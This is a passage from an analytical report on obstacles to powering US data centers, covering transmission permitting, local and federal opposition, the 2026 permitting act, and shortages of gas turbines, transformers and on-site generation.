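| 2023 | 55 |
| 2024 | 322 |

Americans for a Clean Energy Grid campaigns for more transmission, but the count is easy to check because utilities report completed lines. A single year's total can be misleading because a line counts only when it is finished, and one long project can exceed all the others completed that year. The fall from 1,700 miles is too large to be explained by this variation. Permits can't explain all of it either, because utilities have put more of their money into local lines and replacements for old equipment, which earn them a regulated profit and seldom need another state's consent.

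### SunZia, stage by stage

The SunZia power line runs about 550 miles from wind farms in central New Mexico to Arizona and can carry 3,000 MW. Much of the route crosses federal land, so the Bureau of Land Management had to prepare a full environmental impact statement.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Developers propose the line |
| May 2009 | The bureau begins its environmental review |
| June 2013 | The bureau publishes the final impact statement |
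| January 2015 | The bureau approves the route |
| 2016 | Arizona approves its part of the line |
| 2018 | New Mexico turns the line down |
| May 2023 | The bureau approves a changed route after a second review |
| September 2023 | Construction begins |
| January 2024 | Tribes and conservation groups sue |
| 2026 | Planned start of service |

Construction takes about three of the 20 years. The first federal review took five years and eight months. The last 19 months came after the final impact statement, while the Defense Department argued that the line would interfere with tests at White Sands Missile Range. If the bureau had met a two-year deadline, it would have finished 44 months earlier, in 2011. The developers would still have needed New Mexico's approval, and customers for wind power, which was more expensive then than it is now. A faster review might have saved them all 44 months,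 or New Mexico might just have refused approval sooner.

The second review was needed because the route changed, partly to move the line away from the missile range. Reformers could fairly call this a failure of federal coordination, because two federal departments disagreed about the line for years. A deadline for the environmental study alone would not have resolved that disagreement.

The lawsuit, by contrast, barely delayed SunZia. The Tohono O'odham Nation, the San Carlos Apache Tribe and two conservation groups argued that the government had not properly consulted the tribes about Arizona's San Pedro Valley, which they regard as a historic and cultural landscape. A judge refused to halt construction and dismissed the case in 2024. An appeals court revived it in May 2025, but by then construction was so far along that a win now would do little to keep towers out of the valley.

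### Refusals by counties and neighbors

Most power plants and nearly all data centers need local zoning approval, whether or not a federal agency is involved. A county can reject a project, require it to be so far from the nearest house that it doesn't fit on the site, or impose a moratorium while it writes new rules. *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States* (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, Columbia University, 2025) found severe restrictions on renewable energy in 459 counties and municipalities across 44 states, and organized opposition to 498 projects. Since 2021, Ohio has allowed its counties to ban large wind and solar farms, but not gas plants.

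Developers rank local resistance among the main reasons they cancel projects. In a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory survey published in 2024, companies that build large wind and solar farms said they had canceled about a third of the siting applications they submitted over the previous five years. About half of the applications faced delays of six months or more. The three leading causes of cancellation were local ordinances or zoning, grid connection and community opposition. Developers may prefer to blame others for a project that was simply unprofitable, but that probably doesn't explain why they ranked local rules and opposition above federal reviews, which they could have blamed just as easily.

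Data centers now meet the same resistance, mainly over noise, water, farmland and electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, reported that local opposition blocked $18 billion of data-center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. These totals overstate the computing lost for good, because they use announced values and a developer that loses in one county often builds in another, but the increase is harder to dismiss. The opposition also affects electricity supply, because a county that rejects a data center usually rejects any on-site power plant planned with it.

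A one-year moratorium adds little delay if the site must wait until 2029 for a transformer, but it can eliminate much of the time a developer hoped to save by choosing on-site power.

### Federal obstruction of wind and solar

Since January 2025, the federal government has also caused delays on purpose. President Trump began his second term by suspending new leases and permits for wind farms. In July 2025, the Interior Department required the secretary's office to sign off on dozens of routine steps for wind and solar projects. Some of these steps, such as advising developers on protected birds, also affect projects on private land.

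The government then stopped projects that already had their permits. In August 2025, it halted Revolution Wind, a 704 MW wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete, and a judge let work resume a month later. In December, it suspended five offshore wind farms under construction, citing national security. The developers again went to court and won permission to continue within weeks. A month-long stoppage is much shorter than a four-year review, but it comes after the developer has borrowed most of the money and hired the ships. It also raises the risk for later investors, who can no longer treat a federal permit as final.

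The stoppages nearly ended the effort to reform permitting. In *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (2026), the Institute for Progress asked why the party out of power would vote for a deal if the president could then cancel the projects it cared about. The two lead Democratic negotiators, Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, had paused the talks for this reason. On September 30, after months of such trouble, *Senators strike bipartisan permitting deal* (Boudreau, 2026) reported an agreement.

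### What the 2026 permitting act changes

The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, 2026. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor. Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026). The table draws on EconoTimes, Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Orrick, *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026).

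| Subject | Before | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an impact statement | 2 years | 2 years |
| Remaining federal permits after the statement | Varied by agency | 90 days for agencies that took part in the review, 120 for others |
| Time to sue over a review | Up to 6 years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Did not depend on a single comment rule | Only those who commented on the review |
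| If a court finds a flaw in the review | It could cancel the approval | It sends the review back for correction |
| FERC's power to site interstate lines | Only in designated corridors | Extends beyond the corridors |

The two-year deadline, the most familiar provision, therefore changes the least. The new limit on the permits that follow could help more, because construction cannot start just because a study is finished. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) describes other ways the bill, as introduced in the Senate, would reduce paperwork. An agency could combine two exclusions to cover one project or accept an equivalent state or tribal review instead of writing its own, and other agencies would have to follow the lead agency's choice of the level of review. A developer could also ask for a full statement instead of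 an assessment. The statement is longer, but a developer who expects a lawsuit may prefer it because it is easier to defend.

The 150-day limit lets lenders know sooner whether a project will face a lawsuit. It won't stop national environmental groups from suing, because their lawyers follow big projects from the start and can file quickly. The change in what courts can order when these groups win is more important. If a court can only send the review back to the agency, the permit stays in force and the developer can keep building while the agency fixes its analysis.

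#### Protection for permits already issued

Section 1401 addresses the offshore wind problem by barring the government from changing or revoking certain permits when that would interfere with building a project or running it at normal capacity. It covers projects with non-federal sponsors in general, so it also protects gas pipelines and mines.

Seventeen state attorneys general objected on November 9 that this could force future administrations to keep unlawful permits that no court had examined. The environmental law group Earthjustice similarly objects in its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that none of the exceptions covers an administration that concludes its predecessor issued a permit unlawfully.

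C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a climate policy group that supports the act, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to reply. Its lawyers point out that the section exempts court orders and any action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". They read this as leaving room to adopt and enforce general rules, and they think routine inspections and penalties would seldom count as interference. But a broader exemption leaves projects less protected, because an administration that wants to stop a wind farm can usually cite a law or regulation as its reason, as the administration did in 2025 when it cited national security. Judges will have to decide how much protection the section gives, probably in a case about a project that is already losing money.

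#### New powers over transmission

FERC no longer has to wait for the Energy Department to designate a corridor before using its backstop authority over power lines. That requirement had made the earlier law fail, but a developer will still need FERC to be willing to overrule a state. Grid operators must also plan new lines and new power plant connections together, at least every two years. The act pushes other regions toward the approach SPP has already chosen, which is to plan its lines first and charge developers a known fee. Data centers will have to pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them under the act, which could prevent some of the disputes that delayed PJM's purchase of capacity.

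Most of these changes will be slow. Federal agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures. FERC has 18 months, until June 2028, to issue the planning rule, and the grid operators will then need time to change their own rules. To carry power by the early 2030s, a line that first appears in one of the new plans in 2029 would have to be developed far faster than SunZia was. The act could help sooner with projects that already have a route and customers but lack a permit.

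### The arguments over the act

The White House's economists estimate that finishing every impact statement within two years would eventually raise US output by 0.28% to 0.56%, or $82 to $164 billion a year, and cut the average household's electricity bill by $178 to $251. The two-year deadline has been law since 2023, so the estimate measures the value of agencies complying with it more than the value of the new act. Output would rise once to a higher level, rather than grow faster every year.

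Supporters of the permitting bill include oil and gas companies, renewable developers, manufacturers and the AFL-CIO, according to Geman (2026), in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*. They rarely want the same projects built. Trump has promised record construction, while Whitehouse hopes for more renewable power. Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, expects the two sides to fight over where the investment goes. An administration that dislikes solar farms will write the new procedures and decide how many people work on solar applications. The act has a section on avoiding unreasonable delays, but proving a delay unreasonable also takes time.

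*Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that even environmental groups fighting the bill consider its grid provisions vital to US climate goals. Earthjustice calls parts of the bill "very positive". The groups object to other provisions, particularly those that make gas pipelines easier to approve and give judges and states less power. Several tribal groups opposed the act because it weakens their part in reviews of historic sites. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) notes that House Democrats who voted no heavily outnumbered those who voted yes.

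The act also narrows the states' power under the Clean Water Act to refuse federally permitted projects that would harm their rivers, which also concerns the 17 attorneys general. Arnold & Porter says states can still enforce their own water quality standards, but calls the higher standard of evidence for their decisions "likely meaningful". The tighter limits could help gas pipelines in particular, because a state that cannot refuse a pipeline under FERC's siting rules can sometimes block it on water quality grounds.

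Whether reviews are worth the delay depends on what they achieve, which is harder to measure than the years they take. A review can move a power line away from a nesting area or give a town notice of a pipeline before construction begins. It can also catch mistakes while they are cheap to correct, since changing a line's route on a map costs far less than moving its towers. Much of this value comes from the comment period and the comparison of alternatives, and a well-staffed agency could probably complete both in two years.

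The limits on courts involve a more direct tradeoff, because they get power to waiting data centers sooner by weakening the legal rights of people along the route. Agencies won about four-fifths of the appeals studied by the Breakthrough Institute, so those cases delayed certainty without changing the result. In the other fifth, the agency had broken the law. Under the new rules, someone who learns of a project after the comment period cannot challenge the review, and someone who sues and wins may get a corrected document only after the line has been built.

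## How fast factories can make more turbines and transformers

Factories for gas turbines and large transformers have more orders than they can fill, and most buyers now wait years for delivery. A permit does little for a developer whose turbine will not arrive until 2031. Hardly anyone disputes the long waits, but people disagree about how long the shortage will last. Manufacturers may catch up within a few years as they add machines and workers. If they do not, factory growth will limit, well into the 2030s, how fast gas plants and substations can expand, almost regardless of what buyers will pay.

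### Making a large gas turbine

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades that turn a shaft. One of the largest models can produce more than 400 MW. The exhaust reaches the first row of blades at up to about 1,600°C, above the melting point of the blades' metal. The blades survive because cooler air flows through narrow passages inside them and a ceramic coating protects the outside.

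Turbine blades with internal air passages are slow to make. A foundry shapes a ceramic core to match the passages, molds wax around it in the shape of the blade and covers the wax with a ceramic shell. It then melts out the wax and pours in a molten nickel alloy under vacuum. The metal has to cool gradually from one end so that its crystals line up along the blade or the whole blade forms a single crystal. Otherwise, the boundaries between crystals would weaken the blade at high temperature. Workers then dissolve the core, X-ray the blade and throw it away if they find a flaw.

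Only a few foundries can cast turbine blades at scale. Two of the biggest, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, also supply the makers of jet engines, so power companies compete with airlines for the same castings. The heavy discs that hold the blades come from another small group of companies with forging presses large enough to shape them. Machinists and inspectors for all this work take years to train.

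A turbine maker that doubles its assembly line gains little unless its suppliers expand too. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, says the bottleneck is the capacity of the whole supply chain rather than demand or capital.

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan make most of the world's large turbines. New competitors face high development costs, and lenders are reluctant to finance a plant whose turbine design hasn't already run for years elsewhere. Mergers have also removed competitors. Siemens bought Westinghouse's turbine business in 1998, and General Electric bought Alstom's in 2015. European regulators made General Electric sell some of Alstom's turbine technology to Ansaldo Energia, a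 smaller Italian company. Patel reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026) that Ansaldo is now returning to the US market, so the shortage has begun to attract competition.

### What the manufacturers have sold

GE Vernova counts both firm orders and slot reservations when it reports its gas turbine orders. A firm order is a contract to buy a particular machine, while a slot reservation is a paid claim on future factory output that the customer has not yet turned into an order. The combined total more than doubled in a year, based on 2025 figures from GE Vernova's own results and 2026 figures from Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

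| End of | Orders and reservations |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 GW |
| September 2025 | 62 GW |
| December 2025 | 83 GW |
| March 2026 | 100 GW |
| June 2026 | 116 GW |

Of the 116 GW, 53 GW was firm orders and 63 GW was reservations. Customers converted 10 GW of reservations into orders during the second quarter, a sign that many intend to buy. But the reservations, which make up more than half of the total, could still shrink if buyers gave up their deposits.

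Siemens Energy had 69 GW of orders at the end of June, after booking 15 GW and shipping 6 GW in the quarter (Jaffe, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, 2026). That is more than GE Vernova's 53 GW of firm orders, although GE Vernova's headline number is much larger. Siemens Energy expected its orders and reservations to total 90 to 100 GW by the end of September (S&P Global, *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand*, 2026). Mitsubishi's orders for large turbines were 35 GW in August (Penrod, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*, 2026).

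Large utilities can secure a big share of turbine output. AEP, which serves customers in 11 states, has secured 13 GW of gas turbines (Howland, 2026, *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines*), equivalent to about eight months of production at GE Vernova's target rate of 20 GW a year. AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, calls turbines "a scarce resource" that will become more valuable, which gives other utilities a reason to reserve early too.

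Buyers worldwide ordered 110 GW of gas turbines in 2025, while factories could make 60 to 70 GW a year, according to estimates from the research firm Wood Mackenzie cited in EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). If factories make 65 GW a year, each year of orders at the 2025 level adds 45 GW to the backlog, or about eight months of work.

Estimates of the wait for a new turbine range from three to six years. Siemens Energy gives about three years. Cavada says five or more, up from two just after the pandemic, and Mitsubishi is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. A Wood Mackenzie analyst puts the US average at about six years, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Turbine size probably explains some of the difference, since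 Siemens Energy has been adding capacity particularly for medium-sized turbines. Even the shortest estimate is twice the historical norm, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put at about 18 months.

The turbines on order will add little power in the United States before 2028. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect developers to complete less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027, because satellite images show few plants in an advanced stage of construction. They expect developers to complete more each year from 2028.

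### How long the backlog would take to clear

At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova's 116 GW amounts to 116 / 20 = 5.8 years of output. But the company plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. An increase from 20 to 30 GW over four years is an annual growth rate of

(30 / 20)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

The table shows how the backlog would shrink if GE Vernova took no new orders after June 2026. The output figures for 2027 and 2029 are estimates based on steady growth between the company's targets.

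| Period | Output | Left of all 116 GW | Left of the 53 GW of firm orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 GW | 106 GW | 43 GW |
| 2027 | 22 GW | 84 GW | 21 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 60 GW | 0 |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 33 GW | 0 |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 3 GW | 0 |

The expansion would clear the whole backlog by early 2031, more than a year sooner than constant output would. If every reservation fell through, the factories would run out of work in late 2028. A buyer's wait therefore depends more on how many reservations turn into orders than on how fast GE Vernova expands.

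The company still has to reach the first target. It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter, a pace of 12 GW a year, though shipments vary a lot between quarters. Chief executive Scott Strazik said in July that output would reach an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter.

Growth of 11% a year is fast for heavy industry but slow compared with the growth in demand from data centers. Holbrook and colleagues expect the amount of computing powered on site to more than double each year for several years, so turbines from the big three manufacturers could supply a shrinking share of that power.

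### Why manufacturers expand cautiously

Turbine makers have seen demand collapse before. In the late 1990s, US states began opening their power markets to competition, and independent companies rushed to build gas plants. Developers added about 57 GW of gas plants in 2002 but less than 10 GW in 2006, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. They had built more than customers needed, wholesale prices fell, and the failure of the energy trader Enron in December 2001 made lenders wary. Developers canceled turbine orders, and several of the biggest went bankrupt, including Mirant and NRG in 2003 and Calpine in 2005. Manufacturers could still sell abroad, so their sales fell less than the US figures suggest, but a factory built to serve peak US demand would have lost more than four-fifths of its market in four years.

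A second slump came in the 2010s. Siemens said in November 2017 that the world's factories could make about 400 large turbines a year, but it expected demand for only about 110. It announced 6,900 job cuts, many in its power business, and a few weeks later General Electric announced 12,000 in its own. In those years the industry lost some of the skilled workers and supplier capacity it now lacks.

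A manufacturer might refuse to build a factory even with years of orders in hand, because demand could fall before the factory recovers its cost. Suppose a new production line costs $1 billion, takes two years to build and earns $200 million a year while demand is strong. It needs five years of strong demand to recover its cost. If construction starts in 2027 and the boom ends in 2031, the line will have earned only $400 million, leaving the company with a $600 million loss. A manufacturer that doesn't expand avoids this risk and can charge more for each machine. Ehsan reports in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (2026) that gas turbine prices have risen by 50%.

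GE Vernova had $13.1 billion in cash at the end of June, so lack of money isn't what limits its expansion. It is expanding in ways that limit its possible losses. By midyear it had installed about 325 new machines in its existing turbine factories, and it planned to have about 400 by December. It expects to fit much of the remaining expansion into the same buildings. Jaffe reports that, according to a BNP Paribas analyst, the increase to 30 GW will depend on firm orders. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity, but its chief financial officer, Hiroshi Nishio, cautioned that this doesn't mean it will immediately try to book twice as many orders.

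The right amount of capacity depends on whether data-center demand lasts. Siemens Energy expects the world market to reach 110 to 120 GW a year. It attributes 70 to 80 GW of that to customers other than data centers, such as Middle Eastern countries replacing coal plants, and most of the rest to data centers and AI. If all manufacturers expanded by half, as GE Vernova plans to, world capacity would rise from about 65 GW to 98 GW a year. That would be 12 to 22 GW less than the expected market, but 18 to 28 GW more than needed if the data-center orders disappeared.

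Even the lower market figure, the 70 to 80 GW a year that Siemens Energy calls its base, may be too optimistic. It is more than double the average demand of 30 GW a year that Cavada gives for the decade before the pandemic.

Manufacturers say they depend less on data centers than investors fear, but Mitsubishi's order figures understate its exposure to a fall in AI investment. Penrod reports in *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities* (2026) that utilities and independent power producers placed 94% of Mitsubishi's new turbine orders in 2024 and 2025. But utilities are buying many of those turbines because they expect to serve data centers. Chief executive Eisaku Ito said the effect would be "limited" if some of the projected demand failed to appear.

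### Signs that the turbine shortage is easing

The strongest evidence of easing is that GE Vernova's orders and slot reservations have both slowed, as Strazik told investors on October 28 (Martucci, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, 2026). The company's target had already implied a slowdown. In July, it forecast at least 125 GW under contract by December, a net increase of 9 GW in six months. If it shipped 10 GW in that time, it would need to sign only about 19 GW to meet that forecast, compared with the 20 GW it signed in the second quarter alone.

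Slower signings can mean that demand has weakened or that the earliest available slots are too far away to be useful. GE Vernova had sold more than half of its 2031 output by the summer, and a data-center developer may see little point in reserving a turbine for 2032. FinanzNachrichten reports in *GE Vernova* (2026) that the company's total orders in the third quarter, including grid equipment and services, rose 96% to $29.3 billion, which does not suggest a general decline in its business.

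Siemens Energy reported no such slowdown in its November results. Its order backlog reached a record €164 billion at the end of September, and its executives think high demand for turbines could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). The backlog covers the entire company, so it is weak evidence about turbines. Executives also have an incentive to tell shareholders that demand will stay high.

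Early in 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warned of a temporary peak in turbine orders. In June, they reported a surge in turbines available on the secondary market, where buyers sell machines and places in the production schedule that they no longer need. More resale helps developers who need turbines quickly, because the original buyer has already done some or all of the waiting. It also means that some of the backlog consists of orders from customers who have no project for them.

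Prices for used turbines suggest that supply is still tight. Those in good condition sell for $1.5 to $1.7 million per megawatt, compared with $2 to $2.5 million for new ones, according to Bot Mutiny. That discount of 15% to 40% is small for an old machine that may lack a warranty. Some used turbines sell for much less. Two 14.5 MW turbines recently went for $12.5 million, while new ones would cost about $35 million and take five years to arrive. Ana Amicarella, head of the turbine service company EthosEnergy, said in November that the used market was "very, very hot right now".

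Buyers have also turned to engines and fuel cells, which factories can deliver sooner. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that getting around the capacity limits of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy "proved far easier than many had feared". This is good evidence against a lasting cap on gas power in general, because a shortage of large turbines limits supply less when smaller machines can do the same job. These alternatives matter less to utilities, which still prefer large turbines.

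The shortage appears to be easing partly because some customers have displaced others. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, says so much capacity went to data centers and the United States that many other buyers postponed their decisions. Those buyers could return once waits shorten, and their orders would lengthen the waits again.

The turbine shortage seems likely to be long but temporary. Factories are expanding, substitutes exist, and a drop in reservations could free turbines before 2030. But orders exceed capacity by more than half, and output growing by about 11% a year cannot catch up quickly. A fall in demand would probably end the shortage sooner than new production would.

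### Making a large transformer

A large transformer is as hard to produce quickly as a turbine, even though its core has no moving parts. It consists of copper coils around a steel core, inside a tank of oil. Alternating current in one coil magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetism produces a current at a different voltage in the other coil.

Most large transformers are custom designs. The buyer specifies the two voltages, the power rating, how strongly the transformer should resist a surge of current and sometimes the dimensions of the space it must fit into. Engineers then draw a design and wait for the customer to approve it. A factory therefore can't stockpile finished transformers during a slack year, and a utility often can't borrow a spare from a neighboring utility.

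A transformer's core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that magnetism passes along the sheet with little loss of energy. A factory cuts the steel into sheets a fraction of a millimeter thick and stacks thousands of them. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer of this steel, and manufacturers depend heavily on imports for the rest, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*.

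Workers wind a transformer's coils from paper-covered copper, largely by hand, and it takes years to train a good winder. The coils then spend days in a vacuum oven to remove moisture, which would ruin the insulation. Engineers test the transformer with brief surges of very high voltage that imitate lightning. If it fails, workers must take it apart, find the fault and test it again, which delays the next transformer in line. The heaviest transformers weigh several hundred tons and travel on special railcars.

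Standard designs would save engineering time and let factories make several identical transformers in a row. Utilities would have to give up some of their own specifications, which many have kept for decades so that new equipment fits existing substations. This part of the delay comes from how utilities order transformers and could shrink without a new factory.

### Transformer waits, prices and new factories

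Most of the widely quoted numbers come from Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025, so they are about a year and a half old. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* gives the main results.

| | Substation and other power transformers | Transformers at power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time, second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks | 144 weeks |
| Price increase since 2019 | 77% | 45% |

The two lead times, from order to delivery, are about 2.5 and 2.75 years. Demand for power transformers had risen 119% since 2019, and Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand. Smaller transformers for local distribution were easier to get, with a 10% shortfall.

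Later reports suggest that waits for the biggest units have not shortened. ESS News cites an estimate by analysts at the consulting firm PwC of up to four years for high-capacity transformers, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five. But The Next Web also repeats the 128-week average, so the newer coverage relies partly on the 2025 survey. Both articles describe companies paying for production slots before they have an approved project or a final site. Buyers may also book the same capacity with several suppliers, which would make the shortage look worse than it is, just as duplicate applications inflate PJM's demand forecast.

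Patrick Tarver, who owns the small equipment broker Bolt Electrical, denies that there is a shortage. Tarver told POWER that a standard substation transformer could arrive within 12 to 14 months at a lower price than the large manufacturers charge. That period begins only after the customer has approved the drawings. Tarver argues that utilities wait because their lists of approved suppliers exclude companies that could deliver sooner. Tarver has a financial interest in this argument, since the broker adds 12 to 15% to the factory price, but the claim is plausible for some buyers. A utility that accepts only a few suppliers can face a three-year wait while another factory has room, although it has good reason to be careful when buying a machine that should last 40 years.

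Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to new and expanded transformer factories in North America since 2023. The table lists some of the larger projects, using data mainly from POWER.

| Company and place | Investment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | $457 million | Opens by 2028 as the largest US plant for large power transformers |
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | $150 million at first, later $421 million | Production begins in early 2027 |
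| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | Opens in 2027, for three-phase transformers |
| Hitachi Energy, Varennes, Quebec | CA$270 million | Nearly triples output of large power transformers |
| Virginia Transformer, Georgia | $40 million | Raises output by 70% |

The larger figure for Charlotte comes from ESS News. These sums are small compared with AI budgets. The Stargate campus in Abilene costs at least $33 billion per gigawatt, so the whole $2 billion would pay for about 6% of one gigawatt of data centers. AI companies could easily finance more transformer factories, and some of their reservation payments already help, but they can't shorten the years it takes to build a plant, train its workers and win utilities' approval.

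Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, Penrod reports in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026). With a 30% deficit, suppliers can provide 70 transformers for every 100 that buyers want. By a rough calculation, if all suppliers, including those abroad, expanded by 50%, they could provide 105. That would close the gap only if demand rose by no more than 5% in total by 2030. Demand for power transformers grew by about 14% a year between 2019 and 2025, so the shortage will probably outlast the first new factories unless demand slows sharply.

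The US has tariffs of up to 50% on copper, and POWER reports that its steel and aluminum duties now cover hundreds more products. These tariffs raise the cost of imported transformers and of those that US factories build from foreign steel and copper. Federal and state agencies are offering tax breaks and loan guarantees for new US plants. The tariffs could also encourage domestic production in the long run, but they raise costs while the new plants are still being built.

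Developers also need switchgear, which isolates faults and routes power. The wait for it averaged 44 weeks in the 2025 survey, and The Next Web reports that some suppliers have since sold nearly all of their switchgear through 2028. A site with a transformer can't draw power without switchgear, so even if factories make transformers faster, projects might still have to wait for other equipment.

### Whether half of the data centers planned for 2026 are late

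According to a much-repeated claim, up to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 would be late or canceled because of equipment shortages. The Next Web repeats the claim without a year, cites only "some analyses" and blames the delays partly on missing equipment and grid connections. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reply that headlines about data-center delays are "often overblown". They track individual buildings and forecast that US developers will add a record 21 GW in 2026.

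The two claims don't necessarily conflict. If developers had announced 42 GW for 2026, half of it could be delayed or canceled and the country would still add 21 GW. Announced plans are a poor starting point because they include projects without land, customers or financing. The claim also groups buildings that open two months late with those that are never built, though only the canceled ones permanently reduce the total.

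Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues do not deny that equipment is scarce, but they expect data centers to keep opening because developers will turn to on-site power. Their rebuttal therefore depends on their forecast for on-site power.

It is plausible that half of projects are behind their developers' schedules, and Burke predicted much the same. This is much less convincing as evidence that equipment shortages have halved the growth of computing. Testing that would require a list of data centers under construction at the start of 2026, with the date each one opened and the last item it was waiting for.

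## Whether on-site power plants avoid the delays

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power plants to supply well over half of the new data-center capacity in the United States from 2028 on. These plants still need air permits and fuel, and one of the largest projects now has finished buildings but no power. On-site power saves time only where getting permits and fuel takes less time than waiting for a grid connection.

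### Backup, shared supply and full separation

Most data centers run on grid power and use their own generators only in an emergency. In a shared arrangement, the grid and an on-site plant can both supply the data center day to day. An off-grid data center has no working grid connection.

Sharing the load between an on-site plant and the grid can reduce the size of the grid connection a developer has to wait for. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with a 1,200 MW plant and a 250 MW grid connection. The plant covers normal demand, so the utility has to plan for only a quarter of the load. If the whole plant failed, the data center would have to cut its demand by at least 750 MW.

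In May 2026, Texas approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. Under both such arrangements approved by then, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, can tell the data center to cut its demand or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. These terms protect other customers from losing the plant's power when supply is short.

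Many developers want on-site power only until the grid connection arrives. According to Works in Progress, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis could draw just 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. It planned to keep the turbines for emergencies once the utility had upgraded its lines. Meta, by contrast, has designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to PJM's grid.

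### Spare machines, batteries and downtime

A regional grid has hundreds of power plants, so the others can usually cover for one that fails. An off-grid plant needs its own spares. Suppose a data center needs 1,000 MW from turbines of 100 MW each, and each turbine works 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| Turbines installed | Share of the year with full power | Hours short of full power |
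|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 3,515 |
| 12 | 98.0% | 171 |
| 13 | 99.7% | 27 |
| 14 | 99.96% | 4 |
| 15 | 99.995% | Half an hour |

A developer that wants full power 99.99% of the time needs 15 turbines, while one that accepts 99% needs only 13. It can also leave out the backup generators, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate cost about $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion for this site. The grid alone supplies power about 99.93% of the time on average, with roughly six hours of outages a year.

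A plant made up of many small machines needs less spare capacity than one with a few large ones because the failures average out. With 500 small engines, about 9% extra capacity gives the same reliability as 30% extra with 13 large turbines. But a break in the gas supply would stop every machine at once, including the spares, so some sites need a second gas feed or stored fuel.

Batteries can protect on-site turbines from rapid swings in demand. Thousands of AI chips start and stop work together, which made demand at Colossus 1 jump by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings can wear out a turbine's shaft, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb them. Liberty Energy, which builds on-site plants, said in July 2026 that its data-center clients have on average half as much battery capacity as gas capacity.

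Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, rely on supercapacitors to handle sudden changes in demand. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the existing precedent is 58 MW.

### How much on-site power is real

Holbrook and colleagues' 75 GW of equipment orders is generator capacity, but their 3 GW for the end of 2026 is computing capacity. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, provides a rough conversion. It has more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, or over 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The difference covers cooling and spare engines. At that ratio, 3 GW of computing needs about 4.5 GW of generators, or 6% of the orders. The 3 GW is uncertain, because their article also describes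 it as already running in September, when the Shackelford campus had yet to start.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast more than 40 GW of on-site power at US data centers by 2028. Tim Hade, an executive at the energy company Voltus, said on a Latitude Media podcast that he expected "a handful of gigawatts" of off-grid capacity over three to five years, and 10 GW at best. He said that no data center of 500 MW or more was running entirely off the grid, and that building one takes three to four years. Some parts for the electrical system between the plant and the data center take almost four years to arrive.

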